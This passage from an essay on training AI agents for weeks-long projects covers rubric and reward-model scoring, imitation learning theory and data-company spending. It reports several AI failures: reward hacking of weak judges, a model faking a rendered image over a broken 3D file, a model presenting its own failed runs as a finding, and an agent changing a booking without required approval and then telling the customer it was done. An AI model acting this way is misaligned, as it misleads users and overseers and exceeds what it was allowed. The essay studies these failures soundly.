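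Another reason to expect long projects to require new skills is that short tasks end before some mistakes do much harm. An agent that finishes in a week never has to deal with the problems its database design would cause in week five. If a quick, careless design passes the tests a day sooner, training on one-week tasks may even reward it, teaching the agent a habit that harms long projects. Developers could counter this without six-week rollouts by starting some tasks inside old programs with bad designs. The agent would then learn what problems a bad design causes later, but it would still have to connect them to the choices it makes at the start of a project.

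The experiments are consistent with a position between the two. The chained problems showed that linking tasks together requires a skill that single tasks don't teach, and an agent's decisions can get worse when it is further into a task than it has ever been. But models learned these skills from somewhat longer tasks, and in *h1* they did so without demonstrations. If long projects need more such skills, the natural remedy is to practise on tasks of one week, then nine days, then twelve, and so on.

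For software, developers can probably run the whole series, since even the six-week stage might take a fast agent only about a day. For a crop trial, the later stages would take as long as the trial itself, so the agent would have to make one large jump from short tasks to the full project. Transfer would save the most time there, but none of these experiments tested such a jump.

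## Reward for projects with no clear test of success

An agent learns from practice on longer and longer tasks only if each attempt gets a score. The third premise of the case for rollouts is therefore that developers can score the results of long projects. Some long projects come with a test that a computer can run. For many others, experts have to judge the result, or nobody knows for years whether it was good.

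### Three ways to find out whether a project succeeded

If an agent spends six weeks moving a company's billing system to a new database, a program can check the result by feeding last year's orders into the new system and comparing its invoices with the ones the company sent. A mathematical proof written in a language that a computer can check has an even clearer test of success. Developers can use such checks as a reward, just as DeepSeek used the answers to maths problems.

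Even here, an agent can pass the check without doing the work. The billing agent could store last year's invoices and print them on request, so the developer would have to hide some orders from it.

Automatic checks can cover more work than one might expect. Microsoft's *ThinkingBox* (2026) tests customer service agents by examining the records they leave, not what they tell the customer. In one task, a traveller asks to change the room on a $1,450 hotel booking, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and told the traveller it was done. Microsoft then trained the model on other tasks, using the same kind of check as a reward. After 50 training steps, the model left the booking unchanged in all 20 attempts. The number of the benchmark's 507 tasks that it passed on every one of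 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107.

Other projects need an expert's judgement. If a hospital asks for a report on whether to replace its scanners, no program can compare the recommendation with a right answer. Someone who has bought scanners before could read the report in a day and notice that it ignores the cost of retraining staff, though another expert might think this hardly matters.

Sometimes even experts have to wait to learn whether a project succeeded. A company that spends two months designing a product learns whether the design was good from its sales, perhaps a year later. By then, a competitor's price cut may have affected sales more than the design did. As with the database designs, it could take hundreds of launches to tell good designs from poor ones. A research direction can take even longer than a product to produce useful results.

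Developers can avoid the wait by using projects whose outcome they already know. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which agents try to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. A developer could turn this kind of score into a reward. But people had already chosen the problem and the measure of improvement, and they knew that a good solution existed. Choosing a research direction is hard in large part because researchers don't know whether one exists. The supply of such projects is also limited, because a paper can't be used once it enters the models' training data.

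The newsletter *AI #172* quotes the computer scientist Dawn Song on a similar project for expert work, Agents' Last Exam. More than 300 experts helped build the exam, which covers 55 occupations. Each task comes from a real project that an expert had finished, converted into a form that can be graded objectively. So people can turn some work that a program couldn't check into tasks that it can, although the conversion presumably loses any part of the expert's standard that nobody could turn into a test.

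### Written scoring guides

For work without a test, developers can have a language model score the result using a written guide, called a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats ordinary pass/fail checking as a rubric with one criterion. A longer rubric lists several things that a good result should or shouldn't contain and gives each a weight.

A rubric for the scanner report might give 5 points for comparing the prices and running costs, 4 for estimating how many patients would benefit, and −3 for contradicting its own figures. The usual formula ignores the minus signs, adds the weights of the good features the judge finds and the bad features the judge doesn't find, and divides by the total weight, here 12. A consistent report that compares the prices and running costs but omits the patient estimate would score (5 + 3)/12, or 0.67. Training then uses this score like any other reward.

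Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of the resulting improvement is real. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, with a weak judge in some runs and a strong one in others. Every 25 training iterations, three leading models checked the same answers against the same rubrics. The researchers then calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected.

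| Judge used in training | Newly credited criteria rejected, medical | Newly credited criteria rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the model was mostly learning how to get credit it didn't deserve. Its score on a separate medical test peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the weak judge's marks kept rising.

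The judges' most common error was to give full credit when an answer met only half of a requirement. This would be like giving the scanner report its 5 points for comparing prices even though it left out running costs. They also gave credit for claims that an answer only implied and for passages that were merely on the right topic. The strong judge made these kinds of error about a seventh as often.

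A more serious problem remained even with a stronger judge. The trained model scored higher on the rubric, but when leading models compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the ones from before training. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. A long report has even more room to include everything on a rubric and still reach a bad conclusion.

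Researchers are working on defences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the criteria the model optimises against keep changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in a rubric before training begins. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues plant known biases in a judge to study when a model starts to exploit them. Developers can also rely less on rubrics. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which using automatic checks for some questions and rubrics for others worked better than using either alone.

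### Learned reward models

With a learned reward model, nobody has to write the standard down. Experts compare pairs of results, and developers train a neural network to give the preferred one a higher score. If the network gives reports A and B the scores r_A and r_B, it predicts that an expert will prefer A with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If reports A and B have equal scores, the network predicts a 50% chance that an expert will prefer A. The chance rises to 73% if A's score is one point higher and 88% if it is two points higher. Each time an expert prefers A, training raises A's score, r_A, and lowers B's score, r_B. The change is larger if the network had expected the expert to prefer B. After enough comparisons, the network can score reports that no expert has read.

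The network's scores become less reliable when the agent produces work unlike anything the experts compared. Suppose the experts preferred the longer scanner reports because those happened to be more thorough. The network may have learned to favour length, and an agent that makes thousands of attempts will probably discover that padding raises its score. *RubricArmor* cites a 2023 study of this effect by Gao and colleagues. Beyond a certain point, training against a learned reward model lowered the score from a "gold" reward model, which stood in for the true standard.

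### Comparison with a professional's work

An expert can also compare the agent's finished work with a professional's. The Remote Labor Index does this for real freelance projects, such as redesigning an engagement ring or animating an advertisement for a tree-care company. Human evaluators decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8% of projects. Less than a year earlier, the best agent had met it on 2.5%.

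Success on these projects did not fall as the time a professional needed went up, although METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that it does. Outside software, the length of a task may therefore be a poor guide to whether an agent can do it.

Human evaluators are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge. It opened both sets of files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The developers adjusted its threshold until its verdicts on earlier models matched people's, then tried it on two newer models.

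| Model | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

People accepted Opus 4.8's work a third more often than GPT-5.5's, but the automated judge accepted it only 5% more often, so the judge favoured GPT-5.5 compared with people. If a judge overrated every attempt by the same amount, it would do no harm in training, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. That subtraction does not remove a bias towards some attempts over others.

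One of GPT-5.5's projects shows what an agent could learn from such a judge. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures rendered from it. GPT-5.5 made a crude, malformed model and then produced an attractive picture with an image generator. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes, because training will reward the fake picture if the judge looks only at that.

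An automated judge can still be useful. This one put the models in nearly the right order, and agents on the index did better work when a separate critic model reviewed it and sent it back for revision. It may be easier to give useful criticism than a reliable score.

Human comparison would take a lot of expert time at the scale of current training. QwenGyre's run used about 24,600 rollouts, and an expert who spent an hour on each result would need about 12 years of working time to score them all. Developers could instead train a reward model on a few thousand of these verdicts, but this would again give the agent a network it could exploit.

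Expert grading also can't make up for an unrepresentative set of tasks. Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic work tasks. The same model reached the professional standard on only 2.5% of a set of freelance projects.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models Epoch AI tested on its own work in November met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

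In an October round of the test, Epoch gave earlier versions of those two models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

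Epoch scored the work on the same points it would use to judge an employee's, and considered a task ready to automate only at 100%. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this score doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have earned the easier points. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

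GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. This work might have passed a simple automatic check, because the experiment ran and the report had findings. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow when it designed a graphic, but it included so much information that the result was hard to read. Epoch's own designer produced a clean, simple chart.

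The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required picking up a pattern from examples or using judgement. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI systems. Still, Epoch removed one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

An agent could make either of these mistakes in an afternoon. More practice on long projects won't remove them unless the judge notices them and the reward penalises them.

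### Whether recordings would supply the missing standard

Fable 5.1's cluttered chart is a good argument for recording people at work. A recording of Epoch's designers would show what they removed, such as a second axis or half the labels, which their finished graphics don't show. Designers may not be able to write these preferences down as a rubric, but each deletion provides a comparison between two versions, and developers could train a reward model on these comparisons. The ScholaWrite log of students' edits already contains many such comparisons.

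Inverse reinforcement learning extends this idea from edits to behaviour in general. It starts with someone's actions and looks for a reward that would explain them. From a taxi driver's routes, for example, it could estimate how much she dislikes tolls compared with delays. A common version assumes that a person picks option a with probability

P(a) = e^(βR(a)) / Σ e^(βR(b))

R is the unknown reward, the sum runs over all the options b open to the person, and β measures how consistently the person picks the better ones. Suppose a software team chooses ten times between fixing a rare fault and adding a feature, and fixes the fault eight times. If β is 1, the reward for fixing the fault must be higher than the reward for adding the feature by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4.

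With two options and β equal to 1, this formula is the same as the reward model's. In principle, an agent trained on the inferred reward could do better than the team, because it would pursue the team's goal in its own way instead of copying the team's actions.

However, a recording is a much messier source than a set of expert comparisons. The sum has to include the options the team rejected, and many of these never appear on a screen. The method also can't separate β from R, because a team that cares a lot about faults but chooses carelessly leaves the same record as one that cares a little and chooses carefully.

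Mistakes are a worse problem, because a consistent mistake looks like a preference. If a team always underestimates how long testing takes and so tests too little, the method will infer that the team wanted little testing. Similarly, a writer may have cut a paragraph to meet a page limit, not to improve the paper. A record of one team's choices mixes its standards, habits and errors, so someone would still have to judge which choices were good.

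Collecting that judgement directly takes less labour than recording projects. If an expert can assess a finished six-week project in a day, a thousand assessments take about four person-years, compared with 115 for doing and recording a thousand such projects. Recordings require much less extra labour when people were going to do the work anyway, but ordinary work also produces judgements, such as code reviews, referees' reports and clients' requests for changes.

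An expert can also assess the agent's own work, including mistakes that people rarely make. Recordings of Epoch's staff might never show anyone setting a limit too low and then announcing the result as a discovery, so a reward inferred from them might not penalise that mistake. A reviewer who read GPT-6 Astra's report could mark it down for this at once.

When a project's success depends on later events, recording it doesn't shorten the wait to learn whether it succeeded. If a team is recorded choosing a research direction this year, developers won't know the outcome until that direction has succeeded or failed. Recordings of old projects would be more useful, since developers could look for early signs that distinguished the successes, but few teams kept such recordings.

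It would be easier to learn a standard from recordings if the people in them added a short note at each major decision, giving the options they rejected and why. The notes would fill in some of the missing terms in the sum and help distinguish a cut made for quality from one made to meet a deadline. Writing them would take a few minutes a day, and some would be useful even without the rest of the recording.

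## What imitating recorded projects would add

If a company had a thousand recorded projects with notes of this kind, the simplest way to use them would be imitation learning. The agent would learn what experts do in the situations they encounter, but much less about the situations it gets into through its own mistakes.

### How small errors compound

An expert setting up a reporting system may never enter the wrong time zone, so the recordings may not show how to recover from that mistake. An agent trained on them will occasionally make it. The system's daily totals will then look unlike anything in the recordings, which makes a second mistake more likely.

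Let ε be the agent's probability of making a mistake at each step, measured in situations the experts encountered, and let T be the number of steps. In the worst case, the agent gets every step wrong after its first mistake. If mistakes are rare, the chance that the first one comes at step t is about ε, and it spoils that step and all later ones. Summing over t gives an expected loss of about εT²/2 steps. If each mistake spoiled only one step, the expected loss would be εT.

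Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general result, which two of them had already proved. A policy that errs at rate ε when imitating an expert can do worse than the expert by up to εT² over T steps, and in some tasks the gap does grow with the square of the number of steps.

These are the expected losses for an agent that makes a mistake once in a thousand steps:

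| Steps in the task | Steps spoiled if each mistake spoils one | Steps spoiled if the agent never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | about 5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | about 370 |
| 14,400 | 14 | about 13,400 |

The last row is a six-week project at one action per minute. Real agents recover from many of their mistakes, so the right-hand column is too pessimistic for most software work. But an agent that learned only by imitation would have had little practice at recovering.

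### Correcting the agent's own work

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger that teaches recovery directly. It first trains a policy on the expert's recordings. The policy then attempts the task, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached. DAgger adds these answers to the recordings, trains a new policy on the combined data, and repeats the process. With this training, the agent with the wrong time zone would have an example of what to do when the daily totals look odd.

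With enough rounds of this, the agent loses at most about uTε extra steps, where ε is its error rate in the situations it reaches itself and u is the most steps one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always repair the damage within five steps, an agent that makes one mistake per thousand steps loses about five steps on a thousand-step task, not 370. But the expert can't repair some mistakes, such as deleting the client's only copy of its data. When such mistakes are possible, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation.

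Ross and colleagues found that DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. In Mario, the expert it imitated was a planning program, not a person.

A recording made in advance can't provide these corrections, because nobody knew which mistakes the agent would make. An expert has to review the agent's rollouts, though this would probably take far less time than recording a project. Reinforcement learning also trains the agent in situations that the agent's own actions lead to, and it needs a score instead of an expert, which is a good reason to follow imitation with rollouts.

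### When length stops mattering

Imitation can work better on long tasks than the εT² result suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that the number of recordings an agent needs doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. Their result requires that the total reward has a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, and that the agent uses the same parameters to choose every action, as a language model does. The agent must also be able to represent the expert's policy exactly.

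The older result allows for a policy that errs once in a thousand steps, but such a policy would make a mistake in 63% of thousand-step projects and so contradict most of the recordings. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner has to pick the expert's policy from a list of a million candidates. A single contradiction rules a candidate out. A candidate that departs from the expert in at least one project in ten has at most a 0.9ⁿ chance of agreeing with all n recordings. With 160 recordings, the chance that any such candidate remains is below 5%. The candidate the learner picks will therefore very probably match the expert from start to finish in more than nine projects out of ten, whether the projects have 100 steps or 14,400.

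In general, for M candidates, a reward range of R and a probability δ that the guarantee fails, the learner falls short of the expert by at most

8R × ln(2M/δ) / n

Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no method that consults the expert during training can improve on this kind of guarantee in general. When they tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using trained agents as the experts, longer tasks needed no more recordings than shorter ones. They caution that consulting the expert may still help in practice, for instance when the learner can't represent the expert's policy.

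Projects fit these conditions only partly. People are inconsistent, and two good engineers often choose different designs. When the expert's choices vary, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many recordings instead of ten times. A language model also has far more than a million candidate policies, although pretraining presumably makes most of them very unlikely.

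The hardest condition to meet is probably that the learner can represent the expert. Suppose a client mentions over lunch that the budget has shrunk, and the team drops a feature that afternoon. A log of the team's computers would include the decision but not the conversation, so a policy given only the log could not learn when to make that choice.

### The limits of human recordings

Some of the missing information is reasoning that the expert never expressed. Developers can ask experts to write notes, and they can also have a model fill in plausible reasoning between the recorded actions. This reasoning doesn't have to match what the expert thought, as long as it leads to good actions, which later rollouts can test. The method works for decisions that someone could have reasoned out from the files, but not for those that depended on unrecorded information, such as a conversation over lunch.

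Recordings also show work habits that suit a person's speed and memory, so an agent that copied them closely would take too few notes and read too little. A designer remembers for six weeks why she rejected a layout, so she doesn't write it down, but an agent that periodically replaces its history with a summary will lose the reason unless it makes a note. An agent can also read every file in a project before it starts, which few people would bother to do, and can try several approaches at once.

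Meta's logging programme shows that a record of someone's screen can be very different from a record of a project. According to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), the company wanted examples of things like mouse movements and dropdown menus. Those would help an agent operate office software, but an agent that can edit files directly hardly needs them. Toohey reports that staff could pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time, which would leave gaps in the recordings. Landymore (2026), in *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up*, reports that the programme caused a data leak inside the company, which is a risk with any log that covers weeks of someone's work. Accounts conflict on whether Meta trained any model on the data, so the programme is weak evidence of how useful such recordings are.

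Developers can get around the mismatch by keeping the decisions from a recording and discarding the mouse movements. They could rewrite "the team compared two databases on last year's orders and chose the slower one" as commands that an agent can run. The agent would then learn its own pace through rollouts.

Newman stressed in 2023 that a model which imitates people will stay near human skill. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls this limit the human-quality ceiling. Filtering out bad text and hiring better experts bring training data closer to the ceiling but can't raise the ceiling itself. For example, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. An AI model trained on these demonstrations might become as good as the bankers.

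A model that imitates many experts can outperform any one of them if they make different mistakes. In the earlier example, each expert chose the better database design four times out of five. If their errors are independent, the most common choice among 11 of them is right about 99% of the time. But the same decision has to come up in many recordings, and experts trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes.

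More importantly, an agent doesn't have to stop at imitation. AlphaStar began by imitating human players, then surpassed nearly all of them through reinforcement learning. Forethought points out that reinforcement learning already produces better examples than people can, and that a model can also write better demonstrations by thinking about them for longer, though it expects both to be harder than copying experts. Training can therefore start with recordings even if imitation has a ceiling, as long as it doesn't rely on them alone.

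### How much demonstration is enough

Many developers take a middle position, training the agent first on a small number of demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning on its own rollouts. How much the demonstrations must teach depends on how often the agent has to succeed before reinforcement learning works. Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers about questions like this for Epoch AI's newsletter. Several wanted tasks on which a model already succeeds at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. One person said a developer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

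A modest improvement from demonstrations can be enough for reinforcement learning to work. In the earlier example of a project with 40 major decisions, an agent that gets each one right 80% of the time succeeds at the whole project about once in 7,500 attempts, too rarely to learn from. If demonstrations raise the 80% to 90%, it succeeds about once in 68, and a batch of 128 rollouts will usually contain a success. The agent would still fail nearly every time, so the demonstrations would look almost useless in a test of the finished project, even though they had made the rest of the training possible.

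In experiments that compare the approaches, demonstrations seem to help most when the agent almost never succeeds without them. Human replays made a very large difference in StarCraft, where the agent learned little without them. In competition maths, where the base model often succeeded from the start, DeepSeek's cold-start examples lowered the score.

The content of the demonstrations also matters. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' examples had to include some linked problems before reinforcement learning helped, and Abdulsalam and colleagues' model stopped improving when it only imitated its own successes. The kind of example can therefore matter more than the number, and more imitation can't replace practice that penalises mistakes. These tasks were all far shorter than a six-week project, so the results don't show whether an agent would need ten recordings or ten thousand to learn to complete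 one.

Barber and Denain also learned that companies prefer imitation when good trajectories are easy to get but a reliable grader isn't. A developer can train on a single good trajectory, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts with different scores. Many long projects lack a reliable grader, but good trajectories for them are also hard to get. One founder said companies behind the leaders rely more on imitation because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

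Developers could also record only the unusual parts of a project. In an earlier essay, Patel doubted that agents would soon be able to do a small business's taxes, partly because no large collection of recorded computer use exists. Zvi Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi, replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that doing taxes breaks down into smaller tasks, such as tracking down receipts, that come up often and are easy to check. An agent can practise those tasks without watching a person do them. If he is right, developers need human examples only for the remaining work, which may be a very small part of doing taxes but most of a research project.

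Agents should also need fewer recordings as learning algorithms improve. Today's models need far more examples than people do, but Forethought expects AI systems that are very good at AI research to invent algorithms that can learn from examples as messy as those people learn from, and need no more of them. People learn to run projects by taking part in a handful of them. An agent that learned as efficiently would need few recordings, though it would presumably also need few rollouts.

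### Stronger models as teachers

If a model can already do a task, its successful trajectories are an obvious alternative to human ones. According to Barber and Denain, developers already reuse such trajectories as training examples in mid-training, although the companies that sell practice environments often can't tell how much their customers do this.

These trajectories have some advantages. The teacher uses the same commands as the student and has the same kind of memory, so it takes the notes that an agent needs. The record includes its written reasoning. The teacher can also correct the student in situations the student itself reaches, as the planning program did for Mario, at any hour and for the price of the computing. Imitation can also add abilities that reinforcement learning doesn't, as Yue and colleagues found when models imitated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

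But the student inherits the teacher's blind spots. If the teacher never checks whether a client's requirements have changed, the student won't either. Forethought says that models often learn less from data written by models than from data written by people, and that purely synthetic training data often does worse than a mix that includes some human examples.

When a student model learns to do a six-week project from a teacher model, that doesn't show that recordings are unnecessary, because the teacher also had to learn from something. Even if the teacher copied another model, the first model in the chain had no more capable model to copy. For short reasoning, R1-Zero comes close to being such a first model, since it learned from ordinary text and its own attempts. For work that takes weeks, companies don't disclose how their first successful models learned. Those models may have practiced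 on gradually longer tasks, or companies may have paid people to record their projects. Later developers may be able to avoid the expense by copying the resulting model.

### What companies' spending shows

Companies buy a great many expert examples, which they would have less reason to do if agents could learn long work from their own attempts. Millidge makes this argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay that compares the purchases to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which programmers wrote down specialists' rules by hand. He infers that the models still lack the learning ability a truly general AI would have. He says he is fairly sure of his view but that he offers little detailed evidence for it.

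In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that either models will soon learn on the job, which would make it pointless to train them in advance on every piece of office software, or they won't, in which case human-level AI is not close. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's slides. That companies teach such skills anyway suggests to him that they expect their models to keep generalising poorly.

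Millidge put the yearly revenue of two leading data companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at about $1 billion each in 2025. A rival, Mercor, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese report based on The Information. About 91% of this came from companies that develop AI models, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) suggests how much the best-paid contractors earn. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, says that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable, though his company has a financial interest in investors believing this.

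However, much of this money buys tasks that a model can practise by itself, rather than demonstrations. Barber and Denain describe a market in which experts write these tasks and the graders that score them. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A simulated copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex program like Slack can cost around $300,000. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on such training environments. A Mercor speaker in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* says that by 2024 the market was moving from examples for models to copy to tests and environments built by experts.

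This reply doesn't refute Millidge, because he counted environments in his total too, and companies still have to pay people to prepare each kind of work for the model. But the reply greatly weakens the inference to recorded projects, because the rollout side says an agent needs tasks with graders. Published spending figures rarely separate environments from recordings. For example, EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, but gives no separate figure for environments.

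At $400 an hour, a 240-hour recorded project would cost $96,000, as much as 48 RL tasks at $2,000 each. Computing adds to the cost of a task, but the recorded project would still cost many times as much as one task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a developer spends $2,400 on computing per task, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each and five uses of the task. Longer rollouts would cost more. Mechanize sells such tasks and uses the figure to argue that developers should pay more for them.

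Even so, a thousand recordings at that price would come to $96 million, less than a tenth of the sum Anthropic reportedly discussed. A leading company that thought recorded projects were essential could afford them. One that hasn't bought them probably expects to get more from tasks, though a company could have bought them without saying so publicly. Forethought treats recordings and tasks as alternatives. It notes that AI companies have plenty of code to train on but few examples of good judgement about research, and that they might fill this gap either by recording researchers' screens or by building a great many environments.

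Companies may also buy examples of skills that their models could learn unaided, because teaching a skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it again for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but he thinks most jobs depend on knowledge that is specific to one company and often to one week. Recordings from other companies wouldn't supply that knowledge. At most, they could show how experienced people acquire it when they join a project.

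A reader commenting on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggested that a group of agents might need a thousand times as much experience as a person to learn a job, but could still learn it faster than people do with tens of thousands of copies at work. The commenter made an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. Merging two large companies presents a similar difficulty. There are few mergers to practise on and each takes years, so a detailed record of how people handled the last one might be more useful than anything an agent could learn by trying.
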